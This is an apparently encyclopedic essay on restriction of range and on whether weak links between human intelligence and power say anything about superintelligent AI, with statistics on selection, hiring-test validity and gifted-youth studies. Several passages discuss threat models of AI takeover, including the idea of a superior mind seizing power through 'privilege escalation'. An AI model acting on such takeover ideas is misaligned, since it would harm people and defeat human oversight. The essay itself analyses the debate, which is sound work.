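# Restriction of range and the narrowness of human intellectual variation

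## The objection from clever people, and the reply

Restriction of range is a statistical problem that arises when researchers study a group whose members barely differ in some trait. The trait will seem to matter little, even if it matters a great deal in the general population. Height, for example, is a poor guide to which professional basketball players score most, though it strongly affects which adults could play professionally.

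People also apply the idea of restriction of range to arguments about whether a superintelligence, an artificial intelligence (AI) system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, would gain power from its intelligence. Some conclude that it would gain little, because the cleverest humans do not run the world. A common reply is that humans are too alike in intellect for comparisons among them to reveal much about a mind far outside the human range.

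### Stalin and the physicists

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, gave the objection its best current form in May of that year. Someone had asked him what intelligence is, and he answered that it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. By that definition, the questioner pointed out, Donald Trump is the most intelligent person alive, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel accepts the point: he had defined power and called it intelligence. The obvious repair is to define intelligence as skill with abstract concepts, but then the people with the most of it ought to be in charge, and "The physicists are not running the world." He guesses that extreme power goes together with this kind of intelligence even less closely than it does with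 height. (It is a guess. He offers no data for it.)

Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives him authority. Patel thinks games like Go and Diplomacy are misleading examples because their designers built them to reward strategic reasoning and little else. Drawing on the economist Garett Jones, he also writes that people's test scores correlate only modestly with their incomes, while national average scores correlate strongly with national success. For example, Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire.

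Patel doubts that power goes to the best thinker, but this doesn't mean that AI will be weak. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", and in an earlier version of the argument, *What I've been thinking about this weekend*, he adds that obedient AI scientists and coders could give quite ordinary leaders a great deal of power. Britain, for example, defeated Napoleon even though George III went mad during his reign.

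Others had made the case before him. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus argued that intellectuals overrate intellect because they forget friction, the military theorist Clausewitz's word for the difficulties that plans meet in practice. His example is Putin, whom many thought clever until he invaded Ukraine on the word of subordinates who told him what he wanted to hear. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* notes that Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing helped to win the Second World War, but none of them gained significant political power from it. Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman, who in the reviewer's view were less intelligent than Fermi or Turing, had no trouble staying in control.

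### What the tests measure

An IQ test is a set of puzzles on vocabulary, memory, visual patterns and so on, scored so that the average person gets 100. People who do well on one kind of puzzle tend to do well on the others, so someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than not to be quick at completing patterns. Psychologists summarise this tendency in one quantity, the general factor or *g*, and treat an IQ score as an estimate of where a person stands on it.

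The standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of spread in a group, is 15 points on the IQ scale. A person who scores 130 is therefore two SDs above the mean and ahead of about 98 percent of people. The scale only places people relative to one another. A score of 130 does not mean 30 percent more intellect than a score of 100, and there is no obvious way to extend the scale to a mouse or a machine.

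Two further quantities are easy to confuse, and much of the dispute depends on distinguishing them. One is the slope, or return to ability, which is how much an outcome such as income, discovery or power changes per unit of ability. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reports that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Over 30 points, that is a slope of about $200 to $600 per point.

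The correlation is a number from −1 to 1 for how closely two quantities move together in a given group. Suppose the slope is $500 per point, so that one SD of IQ goes with $7,500 of extra income on average. If nothing except IQ affected income, the correlation would be 1. Now let incomes vary for a hundred other reasons as well, until their SD is $25,000. The slope has not moved, but the correlation has dropped to 7,500 / 25,000 = 0.3. In general:

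*correlation = slope × (SD of ability) / (SD of outcome)*

So a weak correlation may mean that ability does little, or that ability does plenty and a lot of other things are going on.

Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* compares leaders with doctors using Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Members of parliament average about 0.7 SD above the mean, chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and medical doctors about 1.2, yet the executives earn three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman take this as a sign that long-range leadership rewards raw information processing less than some humbler jobs do.

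An average of 0.85 SD above the mean can reflect large differences in the chance of becoming an executive. If scores follow a bell curve and the executives' scores vary as much as everyone else's, a man with an IQ of 130 is more than five times as likely as an average man to run a large firm, and about 30 times as likely as a man with an IQ of 70. One commenter under Patel's essay raised the same point by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Only about 1.6 percent of the executives would score more than 3 SDs above the mean, but barely 0.13 percent of the population does, so geniuses are rare at the top in large part because they are rare everywhere. These figures don't show that the ability itself gets these men the job, since a good family and a good school could raise both the score and the career. Power can depend heavily on intelligence without going to the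 most intelligent if it also depends on charisma, appetite for risk and wanting the job.

### Nerds, jocks and mice

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence would kill everybody, answer the objection in *Isn't intelligence overrated?* on the book's website. They grant that many of the most successful humans are politicians, chief executives or pop stars, and that nerds do not run the world. But by "intelligence" they mean the property that separates humans from mice, not the one that separates nerds from jocks. Charisma, they write, "isn't a substance produced by your kidneys." Brains produce it, as they produce engineering skill, so an artificial version of everything human brains have and mouse brains lack would include an orator's skill as well as a physicist's.

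The word "intelligence" therefore has a narrow sense, what tests measure among people, and a broad sense, whatever makes a human brain more capable than a mouse's. The remark about physicists is about the narrow sense, while the fear of superintelligence is about the broad one. The two are easy to confuse. One reason, Richard Hanania suggests in *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*, is that long arguments over the *g* factor may have primed people to picture intelligence as a single scale that includes every species.

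The answer seems right as far as it goes, but it relies on a broad sense of intelligence that includes anything a brain does to help its owner get what it wants. That is close to the definition that made Stalin a genius, and it makes "more intelligence brings more power" nearly true by definition. The question is then whether AI companies are building that sort of intelligence. Patel's complaint was that they train their systems on valuable tasks like coding, and that skill at such tasks isn't strongly connected with power. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives a reason to take this complaint seriously, which is that an excellent result on an IQ test doesn't justify assuming that an AI has broad capacities beyond that kind of task. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, that nobody needs an exact common scale.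 If your sister is better than you at two thousand things and you are better at one, it is silly to insist that you are equal, and AIs are getting better at an ever-wider range of skills. This answers the worry about measurement, but the prediction that those skills will come to include winning people's trust needs separate evidence.

The human advantage over mice may not lie entirely in the individual brain. Grace imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day for a pot of water, and Bob, an average American of this century who can have drinks brought to him from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge that other people accumulated and from institutions that let strangers cooperate. On this view, a lone superhuman mind resembles Alice more than one might think. This does not reassure Grace much, because her best guess is that AI systems would be better than people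 at absorbing what humanity has written down and at coordinating. A reader who replied to Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum went further, arguing that thousands of near-identical copies of one system, pursuing the same goals, would already be a group.

### The reply, premise by premise

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection by comparing species instead of individual humans. The other way to answer it is to explain why differences among humans are poor evidence. In full, that reply has five premises and a conclusion.

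1. Among humans, the returns to ability look weak.
2. Selection makes them look weaker than they are.
3. Humans span only a small part of the scale of possible ability.
4. Returns may jump at thresholds, levels of ability at which an outcome that was out of reach becomes possible.
5. An AI could stand far above the human range.
6. So weak returns among humans are poor evidence about superhuman systems.

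Both sides tend to grant premise 1, perhaps too quickly given the Swedish arithmetic. Grace supports it with the income figure and the remark that Mensa, the high-IQ society, "isn't a major force in the world." The sections "Whether returns flatten among the most able" and "Exceptional individuals in science, invention and war" test it at the top of the range, where it matters most.

Premise 2 is standard statistics, and "How selection weakens a correlation" gives the formula. Members of a parliament have already got through schools, parties and elections, so they differ less in ability than their voters do, and any correlation between ability and success within the chamber is weaker as a result. This weakening, called attenuation, doesn't apply to every case. Barak and Edelman's figures, for example, compare leaders with Swedish men in general, a group that nobody had selected for ability.

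Premise 3 of the reply goes beyond the textbook use of restriction of range by treating the whole human species as a restricted sample of all possible minds. A psychologist who corrects for restriction of range knows or can estimate how widely the full population varies, but nobody knows how widely possible minds vary. Defenders rely instead on a picture from Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model*, a line on which the village idiot and Einstein sit almost side by side. Grace rejects the claim that humans are nearly identical in capability, based on chess ratings. The sections "What it means to call the human range narrow" and "How long machines took to pass through the human range" discuss this disagreement.

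The LessWrong essay *Intelligence as privilege escalation* offers a helpful analogy for premise 4. Much human power consists of holding keys, such as a bank password, a signature that others honour, or a title. Intelligence is the ability to get at what the locks protect without having the key. The essay acknowledges that such break-ins are "difficult and rare" among humans, but suggests that a sufficiently superior mind could manage enormous ones, for instance by inventing nanotechnology. It also gives a reason to doubt this, since no individual in recorded history seems to have done anything so drastic so quickly. "Thresholds and ceilings in the value of intelligence" examines whether jumps of this kind occur, and "Skill, chance and unpredictability" covers how much of an outcome any amount of skill could control.

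Premise 5 requires an estimate of how far AI would be from the human range, which "Measuring the gap between the best humans and AI" covers. Understanding AI predicts that the first superhuman system will be only slightly more intelligent than the smartest people, and that rival laboratories will catch up within months. Human data would still be decent evidence about a system that close to the human range, so the inference to 6 would fail for that system even if everything else in the list were true.

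### A modest conclusion and a strong one

Line 6 is only the modest claim that human data are uninformative about minds far above us. Defenders of the reply often want the much stronger conclusion that superhuman ability would bring great power. That doesn't follow from the premises, because it requires that returns do jump, and premise 4 is only that they *may*. Similarly, someone who has only seen water between 10 and 30 degrees has poor evidence about what it does at 100, but pointing this out doesn't tell them that it boils.

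Several of the best-known doubts about the strong conclusion also have nothing to do with physicists and presidents, so a person could accept all six lines of the reply and still hold them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has spoken of "diminishing returns to intelligence" in an interview that a commenter quotes under the LessWrong post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*. He argues that biology requires experiments, that medicines must pass regulators, and that while chess and Go have a very high ceiling, "the real world has a lot of limiters." Barak and Edelman argue that large social systems are chaotic, so that past a certain horizon the cleverest forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb.

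In the discussion of that post about Amodei, a commenter argues for the strong conclusion from human variation. All human brains run on three pounds of tissue and 20 watts, yet people differ a great deal, so the point at which more intelligence stops helping must be far away. This argument depends on human differences being large, but premise 3 depends on their being small. Both can be true on different scales, for example if people differ a lot in what they achieve but little in how their brains are built. Anyone who uses both claims then has to name the scale each time. Line 6 is also a problem for the argument, because if differences among people cannot show that intelligence is weak above the human range, they cannot show that it is strong there either. If defenders set aside human evidence only when it is unwelcome, critics can object that nothing could ever count against the view, an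 objection discussed in "Whether the reply can be tested". "What human differences can and cannot tell us about superhuman AI" returns to the step from the five premises to line 6.

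## How selection weakens a correlation

Premise 2 of the reply is that selection makes the returns to ability look weaker than they are. The size of this effect depends on what the selectors looked at. An exact formula gives the size in the simplest case, where they picked people on ability itself.

### Selection on ability

Suppose ability and success both follow bell curves in the population and are both measured in standard deviations (SDs). If an extra SD of ability brings *r* extra SDs of success on average, then *r* is both the slope of the line relating success to ability and the correlation between them. Everything else that affects success, such as health, family money and luck, scatters people above and below this line. The scatter has an SD of √(1 − r²), because success has a total variance of 1 and ability accounts for r² of it.

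Now keep only the people above some level of ability, and let *u* be the SD of ability in this group divided by the SD in the population. The line stays where it was, but ability varies less, so the part of success that comes from ability has an SD of only *ru*. The scatter is as large as ever. The SD of success in the group is therefore √(1 − r² + r²u²). By the earlier formula for a correlation, the figure for the selected group is then:

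*r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)*

For example, let r be 0.5 and keep the top 1 percent in ability, which means everyone more than 2.33 SDs above the mean. Most of them are only just over the line, so their SD is about 0.31 of the population's:

*r′ = (0.5 × 0.31) / √(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.31²) ≈ 0.18*

In the whole population, ability accounts for 25 percent of the variance in success (0.5 squared). Among the top 1 percent, it accounts for about 3 percent. Much of the drop comes from excluding the bottom half, which alone lowers the correlation from 0.5 to 0.33.

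| Group, by ability | *u* | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Top half | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Top 10 percent | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| Top 1 percent | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| Top 0.1 percent | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.5 |

The last column never changes because, if the relation is a straight line, selecting people on ability keeps only part of the line and doesn't change its slope. In the earlier example, income rises by $500 per IQ point and the correlation is 0.3. Among the top 1 percent the correlation is only about 0.1, but income still rises by $500 per IQ point.

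Restriction of range can explain a low correlation in a group selected for ability, but not a low slope. Critics of the idea that intelligence brings power cite both correlations and slopes. A weak correlation between test scores and eminence among professional physicists could easily be an artefact of selection. Grace's income figure is a slope, so selection on ability could not have lowered it.

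Selection makes the slope harder to measure. A study of the top 1 percent has the same scatter around the line as a study of everyone but a much narrower spread of ability, so it needs about ten times as many people to estimate the slope as precisely.

### Selection on something else

Few institutions select on ability alone. Suppose a firm interviews everybody and hires the top 1 percent, and interview scores correlate 0.5 with ability. The SD of ability among those hired is still 0.88 of the SD among everyone interviewed, because many were hired for their charm or confidence. If interview skill is related to success only through its link with ability, a correlation of 0.5 between ability and success falls only to 0.45 among those hired.

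If interview skill also helps people succeed in its own right, so that it too correlates 0.5 with success, the correlation between ability and success falls to about 0.35. This time the slope falls too, because the less able people who got hired tend to be very good at interviews, and that skill improves their results.

*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that 174 American colleges and universities made offers to an average of 62 percent of their applicants. If they had selected only on scores from the SAT, the admissions test, the SD of scores among applicants would have been 1.54 times the SD among enrolled students. The actual ratio was 1.2. The colleges also considered other things, so their students' scores varied almost as much as their applicants' did.

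The distortion is far worse when researchers select people for success. If r is again 0.5 but they keep only the top 1 percent in *success*, the correlation is again 0.18, because the formula is the same whichever variable they select on. But the slope falls from 0.5 to about 0.06. Anyone of modest ability in this group got there with a great deal of luck or some other strength, and so does about as well as the rest. We therefore learn very little about how much cleverness helps people in general from finding that cleverer heads of government achieve no more than others.

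Selecting on success can even create a correlation where the population has none. Suppose success depends only on ability and charm, in equal parts, and the two are uncorrelated in the population. Among the top 1 percent in success, ability and charm then have a correlation of −0.82, because a successful person without much charm must be very able, and vice versa. If luck supplies half the variation in success, the correlation is −0.29. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. A commenter under Gregory Lewis's *Why the tails come apart* (2014) gives the example of mathematical and verbal SAT scores, which are positively correlated among students in general but negatively correlated within a single college, because each college takes people with roughly the same total. Similarly, someone who knows only famous people could conclude that brilliance makes people awkward.

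Heights in the NBA, the top American professional basketball league, vary at least as much as heights among men in general, even though basketball is the usual illustration of a restricted range. The average player is about 6'7", by Lewis's figure, which is more than 3 SDs above the average for American men (roughly 5'9", with an SD of about 3 inches). But guards not much over six feet play alongside seven-foot centres. So u is about 1 or a little more, and the formula for direct selection would predict no weakening of the correlation.

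Because NBA teams hire on performance, the value of height is hard to see among their players. A six-foot man gets in only if he is extraordinarily quick or good at shooting, while a seven-footer can get in with less speed or skill. Many thousands of American men are taller than the average NBA player but aren't in the league.

### Why the ablest person is rarely the most successful

The main point of Lewis's essay is that the cleverest people would rarely be the most powerful even if there were no selection and more ability always helped. He imagines that wealth depends only on intelligence and conscientiousness, in equal measure, and that the two traits are unrelated. Suppose ten people are 4 SDs above the mean in intelligence. With so few people, it is unlikely that any of them will also stand out in conscientiousness, so their two scores will add up to around 4. About 500 people are at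 3 SDs, and around a dozen of them will be at least 2 SDs above the mean in conscientiousness. Their totals are 5 or more, so the richest person probably comes from the less intelligent group.

The same thing happens with grip strength and arm strength, an example Scott Alexander (2018) gives in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*. The two correlate strongly, and the person with the strongest arm has a strong grip, but a couple of other people have stronger grips.

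If ability and success both follow bell curves and correlate at r = 0.5, a person who is one in a million in ability is 4.75 SDs above the mean, and their expected success is half of that. This is about 2.4 SDs above the mean, or around the top 1 percent. To be one in a million in success too, they would have to exceed their expected level by another 2.4 SDs. Success varies around the expected level with an SD of 0.87, so the chance of this is roughly 0.3 percent, which is small but still about 3,000 times the chance for a person picked at random.

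Even with a correlation of 0.9 between ability and success, which is almost unheard of in the social sciences, a person with one-in-a-million ability would have only about a 14 percent chance of one-in-a-million success. The claim that "the cleverest people are not in charge" would therefore be true in nearly any world, including one where ability is by far the biggest cause of success, so it is very weak evidence that ability matters little.

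The same calculation can predict intelligence from success. At r = 0.5, a person who is one in a million in success has an expected IQ of about 136, which roughly three million Americans could match. Lewis makes the same point about Bill Gates, then the richest man in America. If Gates is 4 SDs above the mean in intelligence, he is still only one of the tens of thousands of smartest people. A moderately strong correlation should therefore produce leaders like Stalin and Truman, who were bright but not as intelligent as Fermi, although a weak correlation would produce such leaders too.

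Wealth and power don't follow bell curves. A few people have an enormous share of both, and Lewis warns that measuring them in SDs might mislead. But the 0.3 percent figure depends only on people's ranks, so changing the scale doesn't affect it as long as people stay in the same order.

A rival explanation is that too much of a good thing does harm. Perhaps very tall players are clumsy, or a very high IQ brings some problem that gets in the way of earning. Lewis guesses that such trade-offs are common. He doubts that they explain the whole pattern, because in almost every pair of correlated variables the highest scorers on one are not the highest on the other, and it would be odd if every pair had its own hidden drawback.

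Comparing averages can show which explanation is right. People at 4 SDs should do better on average than people at 3 SDs if the relationship is a straight line with scatter, but not if it plateaus. Looking at record-holders can't settle the question, because both explanations produce a richest person who isn't the cleverest. "Whether returns flatten among the most able" covers the comparison of averages, and "Skill, chance and unpredictability" covers how much of the scatter is luck rather than other traits.

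### The dispute over hiring tests

Personnel psychologists have argued about restriction of range more than anyone else, because employers can observe the job performance of only the applicants they hire. For decades the standard figure for the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter.

The figure started out as 0.28. It came from Hunter's 1983 analysis of 515 studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, a test that the US Employment Service gave to workers in hundreds of occupations. The 1998 review used his result for jobs of medium complexity. Most of the studies measured performance by supervisors' ratings, which are noisy. Hunter assumed that two supervisors' ratings of the same worker would correlate 0.60, so he divided 0.28 by the square root of 0.60, which gave 0.36. He then estimated that ability varied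 only 0.67 times as much among the workers in a typical study as among the people who had applied for the job. Correcting for that raised the correlation to 0.51.

Sackett and colleagues accept the first correction and reject the second. The employers in these studies had hired on interviews, references and other methods, not on the test. The highest correlation Sackett's team could find between another kind of hiring method and an ability test was about 0.5. Selection on a method with that correlation leaves the SD of ability at 0.9 or more unless the employer rejects over 90 percent of applicants. For the SD to fall to Hunter's 0.67, almost every firm would have needed to hire very selectively on something very close to an ability test.

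Hunter had no data on applicants, so he pooled workers from all the jobs as a stand-in. A later batch of 264 studies, done the same way, gave a ratio of 0.94. Sackett and colleagues therefore leave out the correction, add some European data, and arrive at 0.31. They also admit that they used the faulty methods in their own research and taught them to their students.

In *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) sharply criticize Sackett's team for arguing from theory when the test's manual reports the SD of every sample. They argue that if workers vary less than the workforce at large, researchers should correct for it whatever the cause. Besides hiring, the many possible causes include firms sacking weak recruits and promoting strong ones, and the best candidates taking jobs elsewhere.

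They recommend a more elaborate correction, which raises the observed correlation from 0.32 to 0.74 for professional and managerial jobs and from 0.13 to 0.39 for unskilled jobs. It is unsettling that respected researchers can get either 0.31 or 0.74 from largely the same studies. But the uncorrected correlation is already higher for the complex jobs, so the finding that ability matters more in those jobs doesn't depend on who is right.

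In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) repeated Hunter's method on the raw data from the newer studies, which covered about 38,000 people. The estimated SD of applicants was only 6 percent larger than that of workers. For the older studies, they used a reanalysis by Salgado and Moscoso (2019), *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, which had found an SD ratio of 0.77 where Hunter found 0.67. Adjusting for the difference between applicants and the whole workforce raised the 0.77 to 0.86.

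They also cite a 1984 review in which ability tests had an observed correlation with job performance of 0.34 among existing staff, 0.30 among applicants when the employer ignored the test, and 0.26 when the employer used the test to choose. The last figure is the lowest, as we would expect if direct selection causes most of the weakening.

Sackett's side seems to be right that Hunter overcorrected, but the more damaging objection has little to do with restriction of range. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, argue that a boss's opinion is a poor measure of how well somebody does a job. They took another of Hunter's data sets and corrected it for noise but not for range. Ability correlated 0.27 with supervisors' ratings and 0.49 with hands-on tests, in which workers are scored while doing the tasks of the job.

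Ability therefore seems to improve people's work more than it improves their supervisors' opinion of them. This slightly supports Patel's view that power depends on other people's trust, although rating an employee is very different from voting in an election.

Newer data give even lower estimates. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, a meta-analysis (a pooling of many studies) that Sackett co-wrote, covers 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people in total. The average correlation is 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after.

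In *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability Validity Coefficients*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) compared 649 correlations from several periods. They found that applicants for any given job have become more alike in ability, which they offer as an explanation for the decline. More people now go to university, and employers ask for degrees, so applicants have already sorted themselves before anyone tests them. About three quarters of the studies now need almost no correction when the comparison group is applicants for the same job. In the most extreme contrast, ability accounted for 42.3 percent of the variance in performance in the old corrected figures and 2.6 percent in the recent ones.

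If that explanation is right, the recent low figures are partly a product of restriction of range. The restriction happens at school and university, before the employer's records begin, so a correction back to the applicants won't undo it. That correction is enough for an employer, who only has to choose among the people who apply, but not for someone who wants to know how well ability predicts job performance across humanity. A correlation of 0.22 among today's applicants is compatible with a considerably higher one in the whole population, but nobody can say how much higher without knowing how much narrower the applicants' range of ability is.

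The dispute continues. Woods and Patterson (2024), in *A critical review of the use of cognitive ability testing for selection*, want employers to give the tests less weight in graduate hiring and perhaps drop them. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, argue that Sackett's ranking of hiring methods is unfair because it corrects some of them for range restriction and not others. Six of the critics, including Ones and Cucina, published *In defence of cognitive ability testing* in September 2025. *Validity of constructed-response situational judgement tests in health professions education*, a meta-analysis of tests for admission to medical and similar courses, illustrates how far apart the two sides remain. One side would raise a raw correlation by at most 30 percent, and the other by 30 to over 70 percent.

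For premise 2, this means that selection weakens correlations, but we can't assume it has weakened any particular one by much. Psychologists who spent their careers on the problem, with tens of thousands of test scores, may have overcorrected for decades. Merely citing restriction of range is therefore not enough to explain away the weak link between intellect and political power.

### Where the correction stops

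A correction for restricted range estimates the correlation in a particular population. Sackett and colleagues write that personnel psychologists want to know how well a hiring method would predict performance among the applicants.

Besides knowing how widely the applicants vary, the psychologist has to assume that the relation is a straight line, with about the same scatter all along it. Suppose instead that success rises with IQ up to 120 and is flat above that. A researcher who studies only people above 120 will find a correlation of zero, and the correction will leave it at zero however narrow the group was. The researcher would wrongly conclude that IQ makes no difference at any level. A colleague who studies only people below 120 would wrongly predict much greater success at 150 than at 120. Neither could detect the bend without data from the missing part of the range.

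Such data exist for humans, or could be collected, but a superintelligence would be outside the human range altogether. If it were 20 SDs above the human mean, and if the scale meant anything that far out, a slope of 0.5 would put its expected success at 10 SDs above the mean. The section "Whether the reply can be tested" examines arguments that multiply a slope by a gap in this way. Restriction of range doesn't support that calculation. A psychologist can use the correction to get from the top 1 percent of humans back to all humans, but it can't show whether the line stays straight, bends upward or goes flat beyond the highest-scoring person anyone has tested.

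## Whether returns flatten among the most able

Psychologists and economists have studied very able people to see whether returns to ability flatten at the top of the human range. In income, science and invention, they mostly find that more ability keeps helping, even within the top 1 percent. The main exception is a Swedish study of earnings, and data from Finland and Norway contradict it.

### What "intelligence stops mattering" could mean

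The boldest version of the idea is that returns stop. Above some IQ, usually 120, extra points bring nothing or even do harm. Psychologists call this the threshold hypothesis, which is a confusing name, because it describes a ceiling on the value of ability and not a level at which something new becomes possible. (A few researchers do look for thresholds of the ordinary kind. *Examining the Existence of Cognitive Thresholds in Highly Quantitative College Courses* takes up the suggestion that students below a certain score do badly in very mathematical courses even if they get good grades elsewhere.)

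A milder claim is that returns diminish, so that going from an IQ of 130 to 145 helps less than going from 100 to 115. Whether this is true can depend on whether returns are measured in percentages or in money. Suppose each SD of ability adds 20 percent to a man's income, and the average man earns €30,000. The percentage return is constant, but the first SD is worth €6,000 a year, the next €7,200 and the one after that €8,640.

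People also point out that the richest person is never the cleverest. Lewis showed that we should expect this even if more ability always helps, so it supports neither of the other claims.

The threshold hypothesis, usually credited to the psychologist J. P. Guilford, started as a claim about creativity. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, find little support for it. Several of the studies in its favour were small, and their estimates of the threshold differ. Most larger studies found no threshold, and neither did Guilford. Wai and Brown aren't neutral, since they also worked on the largest test of the hypothesis, but the lack of an agreed location counts against any theory of a threshold.

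### Four cohorts

In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) tested whether returns flatten among the most able. They used four long-running surveys with a total of 48,558 participants: the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study, which began in 1957, two American surveys of young people that began in 1979 and 1997, and a British survey of people born in 1970. Each survey tested its members in youth and later recorded how they fared in education, work, health and social life. For each outcome, Brown and colleagues compared a straight-line relation with a curved one.

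Most outcomes either improved with ability in a roughly straight line or were almost unrelated to it. Ability accounted for between 0.2 and 25.6 percent of the variance, depending on the outcome. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line hardly ever improved the fit meaningfully, typically explaining less than an additional 1 percent of the variance.

The small size of the bends is weaker evidence against a plateau than it seems. Suppose ability accounts for a quarter of the variance in some outcome, which is about the largest share found, and the benefit stops at an IQ of 120. Only 9 percent of people are above 120, so a straight line would still fit nearly everybody. The correct curve would explain only about 0.7 percentage points more of the variance, which most readers would dismiss as trivial. If the benefit stopped at 100, the improvement would be almost 7 points, which would be obvious.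 So the small bends rule out a plateau at 100, but not one at 120.

Brown and colleagues found some bends, but most did not recur from one survey to the next. This counts against a plateau at 120, which should produce the same bend in every survey. Each survey included thousands of people, so even a small bend should be detectable.

Two smaller projects reached similar conclusions. Clearer Thinking ran its own tests and found that IQ was related to most outcomes about as strongly among low scorers as among average and high scorers. Gladstone and Barrett (2023), in *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability*, looked at the finances of 5,858 members of the British survey at age 46. Most of their measures moved in one direction as childhood ability rose. Borrowing was an exception, since people near the middle of the ability range owed more than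 people at either end. Gladstone and Barrett suggest that the least able may not be offered much credit and the most able may not need it.

We can't learn much about exceptional people from this. In a representative sample of 48,558, we would expect about 1,100 people with an IQ above 130, about 65 above 145, and only about five in the top 1 in 10,000. The tests also have a maximum score, so they can't distinguish between the people who reach it.

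### Differences inside the top 1 percent

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, avoids both problems. Stanley looked for very able children and gave them a test that was much too hard for their age.

Lubinski and Benbow's *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* describes how children of 12 or 13 who scored in the top 3 percent on an ordinary school test could sit the SAT, which is meant for college applicants four or five years older. Most had never studied algebra formally. Their scores had clustered at the top of the school test, but on the SAT they spread out as widely as those of high-school students. A score of 390 in maths put a child in about the top 1 percent for their age, 500 in the top 1 in 200, and 700 in the top 1 in 10,000. The researchers followed more than 5,000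 people, in several cohorts, into adulthood.

Robertson, Smeets and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis*, use SMPY to argue that there is no level of ability beyond which differences stop mattering. The usual comparison is between the top and bottom quarters of the top 1 percent, so everyone in it was far above an IQ of 120. Two decades later, 13.2 percent of the top quarter held a patent, against 4.8 percent of the bottom quarter. The shares with an income in the top 5 percent were 10.5 and 4.8 percent.

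Researchers often give such results as odds ratios. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds of having a patent were 13.2 to 86.8 in the top quarter and 4.8 to 95.2 in the bottom quarter, which gives an odds ratio of 3.0. The odds ratio for high income is 2.3. Even in the top quarter, though, about 87 percent had no patent.

Even so, the slope is steep. If ability follows a bell curve, the average member of the top quarter is only about 0.7 SD, or 11 IQ points, above the average member of the bottom quarter. An 11-point difference well above 130 therefore went with nearly three times the chance of a patent. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006), an analysis of 1,975 people, reports that the top quarter also earned significantly more doctorates in maths and science, and got more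 tenured posts at the 50 highest-ranked American universities.

*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* compares 1,586 people in the top 1 percent of ability, grouped by their highest degree (bachelor's, master's or doctorate). Within each group, people with higher SAT maths scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication as adults. The degree therefore can't fully explain the link between ability and achievement, as it might if ability only helped people get into a good graduate school.

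In *IQ discourse is increasingly unhinged*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, Erik Hoel is sceptical of such graphs. His main complaint, quoted by a reader of Steve Stewart-Williams's Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter, is that SMPY was not purely observational. In one of its best-known samples, 95 percent of participants skipped grades, took college courses early or had some other kind of accelerated schooling.

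Help that everybody received can't explain why the top quarter did better than the bottom quarter, but the help may not have been equal. Lubinski and Benbow write that children who score 500 can get through a high-school course in three weeks at a summer programme, and that those who score 700 can cover at least twice as much. A child with the higher score probably also has keener teachers and more ambitious parents. Wai and Brown describe an SMPY analysis in which people who had more science and maths opportunities before college later had more doctorates, publications and patents, even after some allowance for their maths ability. So some of the apparent return to ability is probably a return to schooling. Schooling is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but we can't tell from SMPY how much of it schooling does explain.

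### One in 10,000

Comparing the top and bottom quarters of the top 1 percent also cannot show whether returns to ability continue throughout that range. If they stopped halfway up, the top quarter would still outperform the bottom quarter, so it helps to compare people higher in the range.

Lubinski and colleagues followed 380 people who had scored at least 700 in maths or 630 in verbal reasoning before age 13. By their mid-thirties, about half had a doctorate (counting medical and law degrees), compared with 1 percent of Americans. Medical Xpress (2016) reports on a separate sample of 259 people whom Duke University's talent search had identified in the same way and whom researchers followed to age 40.

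| Group | Doctorate | Patent |
|---|---|---|
| American adults | 1% | 1% |
| Top 1 percent, bottom quarter | – | 4.8% |
| Top 1 percent, top quarter | – | 13.2% |
| Top 1 in 200 (SMPY) | 30% | – |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (SMPY) | 52% | 14.5% |
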